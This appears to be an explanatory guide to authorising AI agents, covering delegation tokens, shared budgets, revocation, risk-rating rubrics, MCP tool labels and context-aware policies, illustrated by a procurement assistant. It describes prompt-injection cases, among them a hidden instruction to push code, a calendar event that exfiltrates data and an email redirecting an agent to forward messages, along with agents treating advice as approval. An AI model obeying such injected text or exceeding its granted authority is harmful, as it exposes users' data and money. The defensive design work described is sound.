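- a delegation token, signed by Dana, which authorises the assistant and sets out its limits and expiry

The delegation token contains references to the other two, such as hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different agent. It can also include an address where the supplier can check whether Dana has revoked it. The supplier has to trust the OpenID provider, the service that vouches for Dana's login. This lets the provider see which services her agent visits, a privacy drawback noted in the paper.

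Dana would probably describe the grant in ordinary language. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate her words into a formal rule for her to review. In their example, a user allows an agent to work on the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders. They prefer rules about resources to rules about tasks because ordinary software can block a folder whatever the agent is trying to do. However, the model may mistranslate, the user may miss the error, and an attacker might use prompt injection to obtain a broader rule. South and colleagues present only a design and leave measuring the reliability of these translations to future work.

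A verifiable grant could also affect who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may have to honour an agent's unauthorised act if a third party reasonably believed the agent had authority. If the assistant orders 1,500 euros' worth of paper directly from a supplier that doesn't know about the 800-euro limit, the company might have to pay.

South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this doctrine will adapt to AI agents. They cite a dispute in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its online chatbot. The decision treated the chatbot as part of the airline's infrastructure and held the company responsible. The case was about information, not a purchase, but it suggests that a company can't easily blame its software.

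A supplier that had read Dana's delegation token would find it hard to claim it believed her limit was 1,500 euros. But it would also learn her maximum price before negotiations began. She might prefer a token that proves only that the assistant may place this particular order. South's white paper discusses cryptographic proofs that could support a claim without exposing the data behind it, but describes integrating them with existing identity standards as a significant challenge.

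### Passing authority to other agents

Suppose the assistant splits the restocking between two agents, a toner buyer and a paper buyer. Under the rule of attenuation, an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. If the toner buyer receives 500 of the 800 euros, it can't give an agent of its own more than 500.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the OpenID Connect login standard, requires systems to validate the entire delegation chain and check that no step grants more permissions than the delegator has. It also requires the delegator's explicit consent, recommends time limits, and allows a policy to cap the chain's length.

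RFC 8693 can record a chain by placing one `act` entry inside another:

```
"sub": "dana@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/toner-buyer",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/procurement-assistant" }
}
```

The outer `act` entry names the current actor, and the inner one names the agent before it. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the token's top-level entries and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A purchasing system that follows the standard therefore can't use an untrusted agent in the middle of the chain as grounds to reject an order, so the authorization server has to catch that agent before issuing the token. If a company combines this standard with the OIDC-A proposal, it should decide which component validates the chain, because otherwise each may rely on the other to do it.

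There are two main ways to narrow a token. With token exchange, the assistant returns to the authorization server each time it delegates, which keeps control in one place and simplifies revocation but adds a delay. The assistant can instead use Macaroons or Biscuits, token formats that let it add a restriction without contacting the issuer and cryptographically prevent the recipient from removing it. White papers and surveys often recommend these formats for networks of agents that span several organisations. South's paper does too, but notes that revoking tokens narrowed offline remains difficult.

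Attenuation stops authority from growing, but it doesn't ensure that each agent receives only what it needs. Under this rule, the assistant could still pass all 800 euros to an agent that only compares prices.

A chain of delegation can also distort the purpose of a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that small mismatches of intent can spread when each agent carries out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule. Dana might ask for the print room to be ready for Monday, the assistant might ask for the cheapest compatible toner, and the toner buyer might order refilled cartridges that arrive on Thursday. Every order would be within its limit. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person, but an agent can do this only if it recognises the ambiguity.

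South and colleagues propose a step that is easier to check, in which the receiving agent restates its limits in structured form for the user or the delegating agent to approve. An accounting agent might reply that it has read-only access to the amount and vendor columns of one dataset. The restatement would expose a misunderstanding about access, but it wouldn't catch the late toner unless it included a delivery date.

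### One budget for several agents

If the assistant gives each of the two sub-agents its full 800-euro limit, it obeys attenuation, because neither limit exceeds the assistant's own. Together, however, the sub-agents can spend 1,600 euros. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a task permits the purchase of one item, but two purchasing agents each receive permission to buy one, and together they buy two. Inspecting either agent's credential wouldn't reveal the excess, since each agent has stayed within its own limit.

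The remedy is one record of the grant, in which an agent must reserve money before it orders:

| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana issues the grant | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Toner buyer reserves 450 | 350 | 450 | 0 |
| Paper buyer requests 400 and receives a refusal | 350 | 450 | 0 |
| Toner order goes through at 430 | 370 | 0 | 430 |
| Paper buyer reserves 360 | 10 | 360 | 430 |

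The system must check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could read a balance of 800 at the same moment and each reserve all of it.

A company could avoid the shared record by splitting the budget into fixed shares, such as 500 euros for toner and 300 for paper. This is simpler, especially if different companies run the two agents, but it can block legitimate purchases. If toner costs 520 euros and paper costs 200, the toner order fails even though the total of 720 is within Dana's grant.

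Reservations also help when a supplier doesn't respond. Conventional software can attach an identifier to an order and reuse it on every retry, so the supplier recognises a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may instead change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the order or trying another tool, so the new request no longer matches the old one. If the first order was for 450 euros and its outcome is unknown, the system should keep that amount reserved, which leaves the agent only 350 euros to spend until somebody establishes what happened.

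### Ending a grant

A grant and its tokens can have different lifetimes. Dana's grant might last until Friday while each token lasts ten minutes. The assistant then has to get new tokens as it works, and the authorization server can check each time whether the grant is still valid.

Dana may also want to revoke the grant before Friday. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another doesn't tightly link the two, so cancelling the token Dana received at sign-in doesn't necessarily cancel those her agents obtained with it. Unless an implementation adds this link, a sub-agent's ten-minute token could keep working until it expires. The purchasing system can still refuse the order immediately by looking up the grant with the `grant_id` in the sample token.

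A fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes, so South's white paper suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential permits, so that a token for one order can't be used to place fifty. For revocation across organisations, it points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that services use to notify each other of security events.

The effect of revocation depends on how far the work has gone. Revocation can stop the toner buyer's order before it is sent, but once the order has reached the supplier, somebody has to ask the supplier to cancel. Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation can't recall information already delivered, so Dana can't use it to get back invoices that the assistant has sent to a comparison service.

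### Authority as a graph

Ibrahim and Li consider tokens too static for agents, because a token's contents stay fixed while circumstances change. They instead store delegations as links in a graph and evaluate the graph at each request. For example, one link might run from Dana to the assistant and another from the assistant to the toner buyer. Deleting the link from Dana would cut off both agents, unless someone else had also delegated to them.

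Their framework distinguishes six types of delegation, which a company can partly combine:

| Type | What Dana might specify |
|---|---|
| Full | The assistant may do everything she may do |
| Scoped | It may order only stationery |
| Conditional | It may order only from the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | It may appoint sub-agents, but they may not appoint others |
| Temporal | Its authority ends on Friday |
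| Group | It may act only if Dana and Milan both agree |

An agent can open a folder only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs, and a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may open the folder. Ibrahim and Li add these conditions to an existing set of permissions and prove that people's own access stays the same and that every access the system grants to an agent can be traced to an authorised person. The proofs assume that the existing permissions meet certain requirements, and each organisation still has to define when one scope is narrower than another.

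The paper applies the framework to a team of coding agents. One agent reads a document containing a hidden instruction to push code to production, but it can't comply because it has no access to the repository. A separate coding agent may have that access. If the reading agent's summary misled the planning agent into passing the instruction to the coding agent, the graph could permit the push.

Ibrahim and Li tested the framework's speed on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with 1,000 operations in each of 13 scenarios. In the largest, which had about 786,000 stored relationships, the median access check took 6.83 milliseconds, 30% longer than on the same data without agents. The mean was 2.2 times as long, which indicates that a minority of checks were much slower. The method seems fast enough for everyday use on data of this kind. The benchmark included no attacks, so it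 didn't measure how much misuse the framework would prevent.

### What the IETF is drafting

Even a company with such a graph needs tokens to learn who has delegated what, and agents from different vendors need to use the same token format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the OAuth standards. RFC 8693 is a Proposed Standard, but most work on agents is still in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after six months unless renewed.

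*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft from April 2026, addresses the `act` entry in the sample token. It argues that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the acting party across token types, or to classify what kind of entity it is. One service might therefore apply its rules for agents to the assistant, while another fails to recognise it as an agent. The draft's first version was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

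South's white paper identified several related drafts in October 2025:

| Draft | What it would standardise | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | A consent process that produces a token naming the user and the agent | Individual authors |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | Carrying the original user's identity into another organisation's systems | IETF's OAuth working group |
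| Identity Assertion Authorization Grant | Using a company login to obtain access to an outside service | IETF's OAuth working group |
| SCIM Agentic Identity Schema | Creating and removing agents' identities across systems | Individual author |

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reported finding no widely deployed token format with a cryptographically verifiable delegation chain. They described AIMS, another IETF draft, as early-stage. At that point, a company could already use token exchange between its own systems, but it would have had to agree on the details with a supplier to extend the chain to the supplier's agents.

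### One agent, several users

When Dana and Milan share an order, the purchasing system can charge each item to the grant of the person who requested it. Shared information is harder to divide, because several people may read the same answer. In an example from South's white paper, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it may reveal them to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them.

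The safest rule is to let the agent read only what everyone in the channel may read:

readable data = officer's rights ∩ first member's rights ∩ … ∩ last member's rights

This can make the agent much less useful. If an intern joins the channel, the agent loses access to anything the intern isn't allowed to see, and everyone gets worse answers. The company could instead have the agent reply privately to each person, using that person's rights. According to the white paper, no popular protocol supports agents that several people share.

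The graph framework doesn't solve this problem by itself. Ibrahim and Li's proof guarantees that some authorised person delegated to the agent, but not that this person asked the question. If the financial officer and Milan both delegate to the same agent, it could use the officer's access to answer Milan's question. A separate agent identity for each user would prevent this.

Separate identities won't help if the agents share a memory. An agent could read a salary legitimately while working for the officer, store it, and repeat it to Milan a week later without opening the payroll file again. The company would have to separate the memories too, or attach access restrictions to whatever the agent stores.

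Shared agents also complicate revocation. VERA, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. If Dana withdraws her delegation, the agent can still open a folder on Milan's authority. This is convenient for Milan, but Dana may wrongly believe that she has ended the agent's access.

### When the user has gone

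An agent's work often continues after the user logs off. South's white paper describes an agent that spends several weeks arranging equipment, accounts and benefits before a new employee arrives. Tokens tied to a manager's login session would expire long before the agent finished. The paper recommends giving such an agent a lasting identity of its own and a way to contact a person for exceptional approvals. RFC 8693 also allows the server to issue a refresh token, which an agent can use to obtain new access tokens while the user is absent.

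The same arrangement becomes dangerous if Dana leaves the company. Her own spending limit falls to zero, and so should the assistant's:

min(0; 2,000; 800; 2,000) = 0 euros

The purchasing system gets this result only if it looks up Dana's current rights. If it relies on a limit copied into a token that the assistant can keep renewing, the assistant could go on buying for Dana after she leaves the company. Closing Dana's account should therefore also end her grants and stop any sub-agents that depend on them. Somebody also has to decide whether to accept or cancel orders already on their way.

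If the assistant itself is no longer needed, or an attacker has compromised it, the white paper recommends removing its identity and permissions from every connected system. Revoking its tokens isn't enough, because a surviving registration could let it obtain new credentials.

If the company still wants the print room restocked, Milan could issue a new grant, and his own spending limit would then apply. An administrator might find it easier to let the assistant continue under its own authority, but then neither Dana's rights nor her 800-euro grant would limit it. Unless the administrator set a new budget, the remaining caps would let the assistant spend up to 2,000 euros on every order.

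## How is the risk of an agent and its actions rated?

Dana's grant limits what her procurement assistant may spend, but an order within the limit can still do harm. Attaching an employee's medical note to an 80-euro order for a back support does more damage than ordering 800 euros' worth of unwanted toner. Organisations therefore sort agents and actions into risk classes, such as low, medium and high, by the harm they could do.

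A company can rate a whole system or use case once, before deployment, or it can rate each action when the agent requests it. The same purchasing software might be low risk when an office uses it to buy stationery and high risk when a hospital uses it to buy medicines. A rating of the use case helps the company decide how thoroughly to test the agent and who should approve its deployment. It is too coarse for individual requests, because the same agent can read a price list or change a supplier's bank details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore argues for authorising every tool call separately, including low-risk reads. But ratings of single actions don't show a company with 300 agents which one to examine first.

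### The usual dimensions

An action is reversible if somebody can undo it. Cancelling an action may still leave some of its effects in place. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that acts on an offer before the other side withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier has already done.

Similar mistakes can affect very different numbers of people. A wrong delivery address spoils one order, but a wrong entry in the shared supplier register affects every department that buys from that supplier. Data sensitivity ranges from low for a public catalogue to high for payroll and medical records. Authority to act depends on whether the agent can only read and advise, can draft an order, or can place one. Reach covers how many systems the agent can use and whether any belong to outsiders.

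The routes by which data can leave, called data egress paths, are easy to undercount. The assistant could disclose a confidential price in an email, but also in the comment field of an order or in the address of a web page it requests.

### Twelve scores and three tiers

The TrustX rubric by Liu and colleagues scores each of these six dimensions, and six others, from 1 to 3. The last column below shows the ratings for Dana's assistant, assuming it works alone, remembers only the current session and can search the web.

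| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | A function or domain | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps with possible knock-on effects | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 |
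| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or outside systems | 3 |
| Blast radius (scale of harm) | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
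| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Orchestrates fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk (harm through accumulation) | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths | 3 |

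The assistant's scores add up to 24, an average of 2.0. The framework turns the scores into a tier, its term for a risk class:

- **Tier 1, low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2, medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Tier 3, high:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent works at L5, the level of autonomy at which the user can only observe.

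Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also raise an agent from low to medium if it is on the borderline.

The assistant is in tier 3, one tier above the medium rating that Liu and colleagues give a typical transaction agent. Another reviewer might score its reach or its egress paths at 2, but its authority to place orders would still keep it in tier 3. To move it to tier 2, the company would have to lower all three scores that are now 3. For example, the company could have the assistant draft orders for Dana to place, limit it to internal systems and remove its access to the open web. Cutting the budget from 800 to 80 euros wouldn't change the tier, because none of the twelve dimensions measures an amount of money.

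Liu and colleagues illustrate their approach with decision support systems, such as tools that advise doctors. Their profile has eight scores of 1, three of 2 and a single 3, for data sensitivity:

(8 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 12 = 17 / 12 ≈ 1.42

An average of 1.42 is below the medium-risk threshold, but the profile is in tier 3 because some of these tools handle regulated data. Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach.

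They also say that the average helps to separate low risk from medium, but it can't do so with whole-number scores. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in tier 2 or 3. If there is no such score, all twelve are 1 and the average is exactly 1. The rules therefore reduce to:

tier = max(highest dimension score, autonomy tier)

Here the autonomy tier is 1 for L1 and L2, 2 for L3 and L4, and 3 for L5. The rules are unclear for an L3 or L4 agent with twelve scores of 1, because the paper doesn't define "borderline". Such an agent should be very rare, since a score of 1 on the autonomy dimension requires a person to approve every action.

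This makes the rubric easy to apply, because a reviewer who finds one 3 knows the tier and could stop. It also discards most of the information in the scores, since an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s gets the same tier as one with twelve 3s.

### Impact multiplied by autonomy

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a finer-grained score for agents in banks. The business line owner rates impact from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns the rating. An agent that only retrieves information has an impact of 1, one whose recommendations go to a person with consequential authority has a 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation has a 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.

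The score also includes the agent's tools. Each tool adds 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The total for tools can't exceed 20. The formula is:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

The maximum score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 go into the top tier, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 into the middle tier, and the rest into the lowest. Tier 1 means the highest risk here, the reverse of TrustX's numbering, so copying tier numbers from one scheme into the other would result in the lightest treatment for the most dangerous agents.

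Dana's assistant might have an impact of 3, given its small budget, and an autonomy of 4, since it refers exceptions to her but makes routine purchases without review. Suppose it has four tools, which look up the supplier register (0.5), read quotations from outside (1), draft orders (2.5) and place them (5). Its tool score is 9, so:

R = 0.6 × (3 × 4) + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2 + 3.6 = 10.8

This puts the assistant in the lowest tier, although TrustX puts it in the highest. With an impact of 5, the score would be 15.6, just inside the middle tier. Even an impact of 10 would give only 27.6, so the assistant could not reach the top tier with this autonomy and these tools. The ratings differ because TrustX rates the kind of action, a financial transaction, whereas this score also reflects how much damage the transaction could do.

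The cap on tool points prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's example agents indexes logs with 60 read-only tools and scores 9.2, in the lowest tier. If the formula simply added uncapped tool points to impact times autonomy, the agent would score 32.

The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier if its score is near a boundary, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim that it never can. An agent with an impact of 7, an autonomy of 3 and no tools scores 12.6, which is in the lowest tier. Forty read-only tools would add 8 points and move it into the middle tier.

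### Maximum or weighted score?

Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Their argument is persuasive for harms that safeguards elsewhere can't repair. If an agent leaks patients' records, the harm is no smaller because the agent had no long-term memory and supervised no other agents.

They also consider the objection that their rule is too restrictive and may discourage valuable tools. Their example is ambient voice technology, which writes up conversations between clinicians and patients. Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features. They reply that early warnings let developers build in safeguards, which makes a product more likely to last.

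That reply is an argument for caution, but it doesn't address crowding in the top tier. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores allow 3^12 = 531,441 combinations, of which one is low risk, 4,095 are medium and 527,345, or 99.2%, are high. Real agents don't spread evenly over the combinations, but four of the paper's seven illustrative profiles are high, three are medium and none is low. If 90 of a company's 100 agents are in the top tier, reviewers can't use the tier to decide which agents to review first.

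A weighted score would put those agents in order, but it can dilute a grave risk. Suppose a bank's agent has one tool, which makes irreversible wire transfers, and each transfer goes out after a short delay unless somebody intervenes. With the maximum impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2, it scores:

R = 0.6 × (10 × 2) + 0.4 × 5 = 14

The agent falls into the lowest tier, for which Narayanan and Nagaraj require only checks on the agent's outputs before deployment. Top-tier agents must also pass tests against prompt injection. The low rating is reasonable if an attentive employee reads every transfer during the delay, but if the employee is away, the agent can do as much harm as one with no supervision.

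There is also a way to combine ratings as probabilities. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) rates an agent by its skills, which are add-on packages that teach it particular tasks. If pᵢ is the probability that skill i causes a violation, and the skills are independent, the probability that at least one does so is:

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This figure approaches 100% as an agent gains skills. Twenty skills with a risk of 5% each give 64%. The paper therefore weights each skill by how often the agent uses it, which brings dilution back. If an agent uses a skill with a 50% risk once and a skill with a 1% risk 99 times, its adjusted risk is only about 1.7%. This may be a fair estimate for a typical use, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent should have the dangerous skill.

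A company could combine the approaches by using an agent's highest rating on a few dimensions, such as irreversible payments and regulated data, to set its class, and then using a weighted score to rank the agents within each class. It would have to choose those dimensions by judgement, because neither paper tests whether agents with higher ratings cause more harm. Liu and colleagues present illustrative profiles, and Narayanan and Nagaraj simulate an inventory of 17 invented agents.

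### Labels on single tools

Rating individual actions matters more as agents do more than look things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 MCP tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

A simple scheme in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) rates read-only tools as low risk and tools with irreversible or externally visible effects, such as sending, deleting, sharing, paying or updating, as medium or high risk. An agent doesn't see a medium- or high-risk tool until the authorisations it requires are in place. Dana's assistant could therefore read quotations at any time, but would see the tool for placing orders only after she had issued a grant.

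MCP lets the developer of a server, the program that supplies tools to agents, attach such ratings to the tools themselves. A March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, explains the four labels, which are all optional:

| Label | Meaning if true | Assumed value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
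| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside entities | True |

The assumed values are deliberately pessimistic, so an unlabelled tool counts as one that may destroy data and contact outsiders. A host, the application where the user works with the agent, can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. It might run a read-only search without asking but show Dana a list of files for confirmation before deleting them.

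The labels are a poor guide to the risk of a purchase. Placing an order adds a record and destroys nothing, so a developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false on a tool that spends 800 euros. The labels also apply to the whole tool rather than to each call, so an order for 30 euros from the usual supplier carries the same labels as one for 800 euros from an unknown supplier.

An untrusted server can also mislabel a tool on purpose, for example by marking it as read-only when it deletes the user's files. When developers first proposed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use information it can't trust. The project decided to call every label a hint and to require hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The MCP documentation page *Class ToolAnnotations* states more strictly that hosts should never base decisions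 about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

A host can more safely trust an unknown server when it marks a tool as destructive than when it marks one as read-only. If the destructive label is wrong, Dana answers an unnecessary question, but if the read-only label is wrong, the host may skip a question that would have saved her files.

Tools can be mislabelled without bad faith. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and advises application developers to check that the two match or to allow only tools on an approved list. For its purchasing system, Dana's company can avoid the problem by running the server and rating the tools itself.

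Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none. In that sample, 72 servers had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 tools, 26.0% had no labels, but one publisher supplied 45% of those tools and labelled them all. Without that publisher, the share with no labels rises to 47.2%. Only 3.1% of all the tools in the census declare a destructive operation.

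Hosts mostly ignore the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what 41 open-source hosts and software kits do by default when an agent calls a tool. In 39 of them, labeling a tool as destructive made no difference, because the host either asked the user to confirm with or without the label or never asked.

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked the user for approval unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. When they paired destructive tools with 25 host applications, the share of pairs in which the tool would run without enforced human approval fell from 60.7% to 5.4% under this rule. The remaining pairs involved destructive tools that carried such a label. The share would be at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts after adding the destructive tools that their automated search had missed.

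So even unreliable labels could prevent a good deal of harm if hosts combined them with the pessimistic defaults. But users would face many more questions. Among tools that the search flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count software pairs, not actual calls, so they don't show how often a user would see a question.

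### Safe steps, unsafe sequence

Rating each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the assistant opens a confidential file of negotiated prices, which Dana is allowed to read, and then emails a supplier, as it does every day. Each step is low risk on its own, but together they can show one supplier what its rivals charge. Taking the maximum or average of the two ratings doesn't reveal the danger, because neither depends on whether the email contains anything from the file. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses the term "session-level action risks" for actions that look reasonable in isolation but shouldn't go ahead given what has already happened in the session.

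The same gap can occur between agents. Under the TrustX rules, a system of several agents takes the highest tier of any of them. For example, one agent might be able to read internal prices but not send them anywhere, while another can send email through controlled channels but reads only public data. If neither scores above 2 on anything else, both are medium risk, and so is the pair. But once the first agent passes its findings to the second, the pair can leak prices, which neither agent could do alone.

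The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it read the private data and send it out. A Model Context Protocol blog post cites a demonstration that used a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a server that gave the agent access to the calendar, and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The post concludes that risk is a property of the session, since users often combine tools from several servers.

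No company can rate every combination of tools by hand. Twenty tools allow 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered sequences of three different tools. To detect the trifecta, a company needs only three yes-or-no facts about each tool, or 60 for all twenty. MCP's current labels don't record these facts, although `openWorldHint` nearly covers some of them. Five proposals for new labels were open in March 2026, and several aimed to add the missing facts.

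Some harmful sequences repeat a single action. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lists a database's records through many small queries, each authorised. An assistant that may look up one colleague's phone number could assemble the whole staff directory in 400 lookups. The paper suggests watching for trends over the session, such as a rising rate of sensitive reads or a widening range of data sources.

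A sequence of actions can also be risky when an agent mistakes advice for permission. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes agents that treat a finding such as "the risk is acceptable under the stated policy" as formal approval. If Dana's assistant asked a compliance tool about a new supplier and got that answer, it might place the order without the approval that company policy requires. This could happen even if every tool worked correctly and no attacker was involved.

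Checks on combinations can easily block ordinary work. The procurement assistant reads internal budgets, reads quotations from outsiders and sends orders to suppliers, so every normal purchase involves all three parts of the trifecta. A rule against the combination would stop the assistant from buying anything, and a rule requiring Dana's approval each time would mean she had to approve every order again.

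*OpenAgentFlow* offers a narrower test. It checks whether a value has moved from a source to a destination that the policy forbids. An order for 12 toner cartridges would pass, but an email quoting a rival's price would not. If the model wrote "about a tenth less than you charge" instead of the price, the check would have to detect confidential information in a sentence that contains none of the original figures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

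## How should the circumstances of a request change the decision?

A risk class assigned in advance can't reflect whether the procurement assistant opened a confidential price file a minute before it emailed a supplier. The purchasing system can take this into account only if a component records the file access as it happens and the rules refer to that record. An attacker who knows the rules can still try to get around them.

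| Context | Possible rule for the assistant | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Order only print-room supplies | Describe an unrelated purchase as print-room stock |
| Time | Refuse orders outside office hours | Wait until Monday morning |
| Data source | Take bank account numbers only from the supplier register | Change an entry in the register |
| Earlier actions | Stop emailing suppliers after opening the price file | Split the work between two agents with separate logs |
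| Signs of compromise | Suspend ordering after ten refusals in an hour | Stop after nine |

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose an order for the checks on each tool call. For a toner order of 450 euros, it would work as follows:

1. The system checks the format of the order and converts its values to a standard form, such as the supplier's registered number.
2. It compares the order with the policy, including any rules about context.
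3. It looks for specific risks, such as a confidential price in the comment field.
4. It checks the budget and any limit on the number of calls.
5. If the order passes, the system places it from an isolated environment with only the access it needs.
6. It checks the result.
7. It records the order, the decision and the reasons.

The system refuses the order if it can't reach a clear answer, for example because two rules conflict or nobody has classified the data. The language model only proposes the order, and ordinary software decides whether to allow it.

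Many agents run on software that omits these checks by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the actual values in each call. An agent with a payment tool can therefore pay anyone any amount unless the developer or the payment service adds a limit.

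Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions can deal with the price file. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by Cloudflare, Silverlock describes a "Trust Ratchet" that removes permissions after certain events and never restores them during the same task. In one example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to colleagues. Once the agent reads the ledgers, it loses its connections to the processor and to vendor support, but it can still post to the finance channel.

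Because an agent may do several things at once, the system withholds the ledger data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. If any of them fails to answer, the agent doesn't get the data. Dana's company could use the same method to block free-text email after the assistant reads the price file, while still allowing orders with fixed fields. Silverlock concedes that the outputs still allowed may not all be safe and that a broad rule will also block harmless work.

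### Need against risk

Security researchers were already working on permissions that change with circumstances in the 2000s. In US defence, fixed rules about clearance could keep urgent information from people who needed it. Risk-adaptable access control, which Robert McGraw of the National Security Agency presented at a NIST workshop in 2009, weighs the need for access against the current risk of granting it. The risk depends on facts such as the person's trustworthiness, the security of the device and network, and the sensitivity of the information. In simplified form:

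permit if current risk ≤ the risk that policy accepts for this level of need

An officer whose unit is under attack might receive an image that they couldn't open during an exercise. The policy sets how far need can outweigh risk, and for some information it may not allow this at all.

This is difficult to copy for agents because someone has to verify the need. A commander can vouch for an officer, but a prompt injection can make an agent falsely claim that its request is urgent. None of the agent systems below lets an agent's claim of urgency override a limit. They use context to set or adjust limits, or to decide when to ask a person.

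### Rules written before the agent reads anything

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a Google research system that writes a new policy for each task. A language model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and context the developer has marked as trusted. It then writes a rule for each operation, specifying whether the agent may use the operation, what values the operation may contain and why. Ordinary code checks every action against these rules.

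The policy-writing model doesn't receive emails from outsiders or the contents of files, so instructions hidden there can't influence the rules. In the prototype, it receives the date, users' email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders. An attacker could still, in principle, hide instructions in a long email address.

Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example in which a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. A simplified version of the policy is:

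```
send_email:    allowed if
                 sender contains "alice"
                 recipient contains "@work.com"
                 subject contains "urgent"
delete_email:  never allowed
```

The model's stated reason for the rule is that the recipient must be on the list of work contacts, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. It would even accept `bob@work.com.attacker.example`, because the code searches for a match anywhere in the address. Conseca relies on experts to check that the reasons match the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler rule language for future versions.

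The test of Conseca used 20 invented tasks involving files and email, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. The completion figures are averages over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Block every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The attack was an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent did so even when its task was to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

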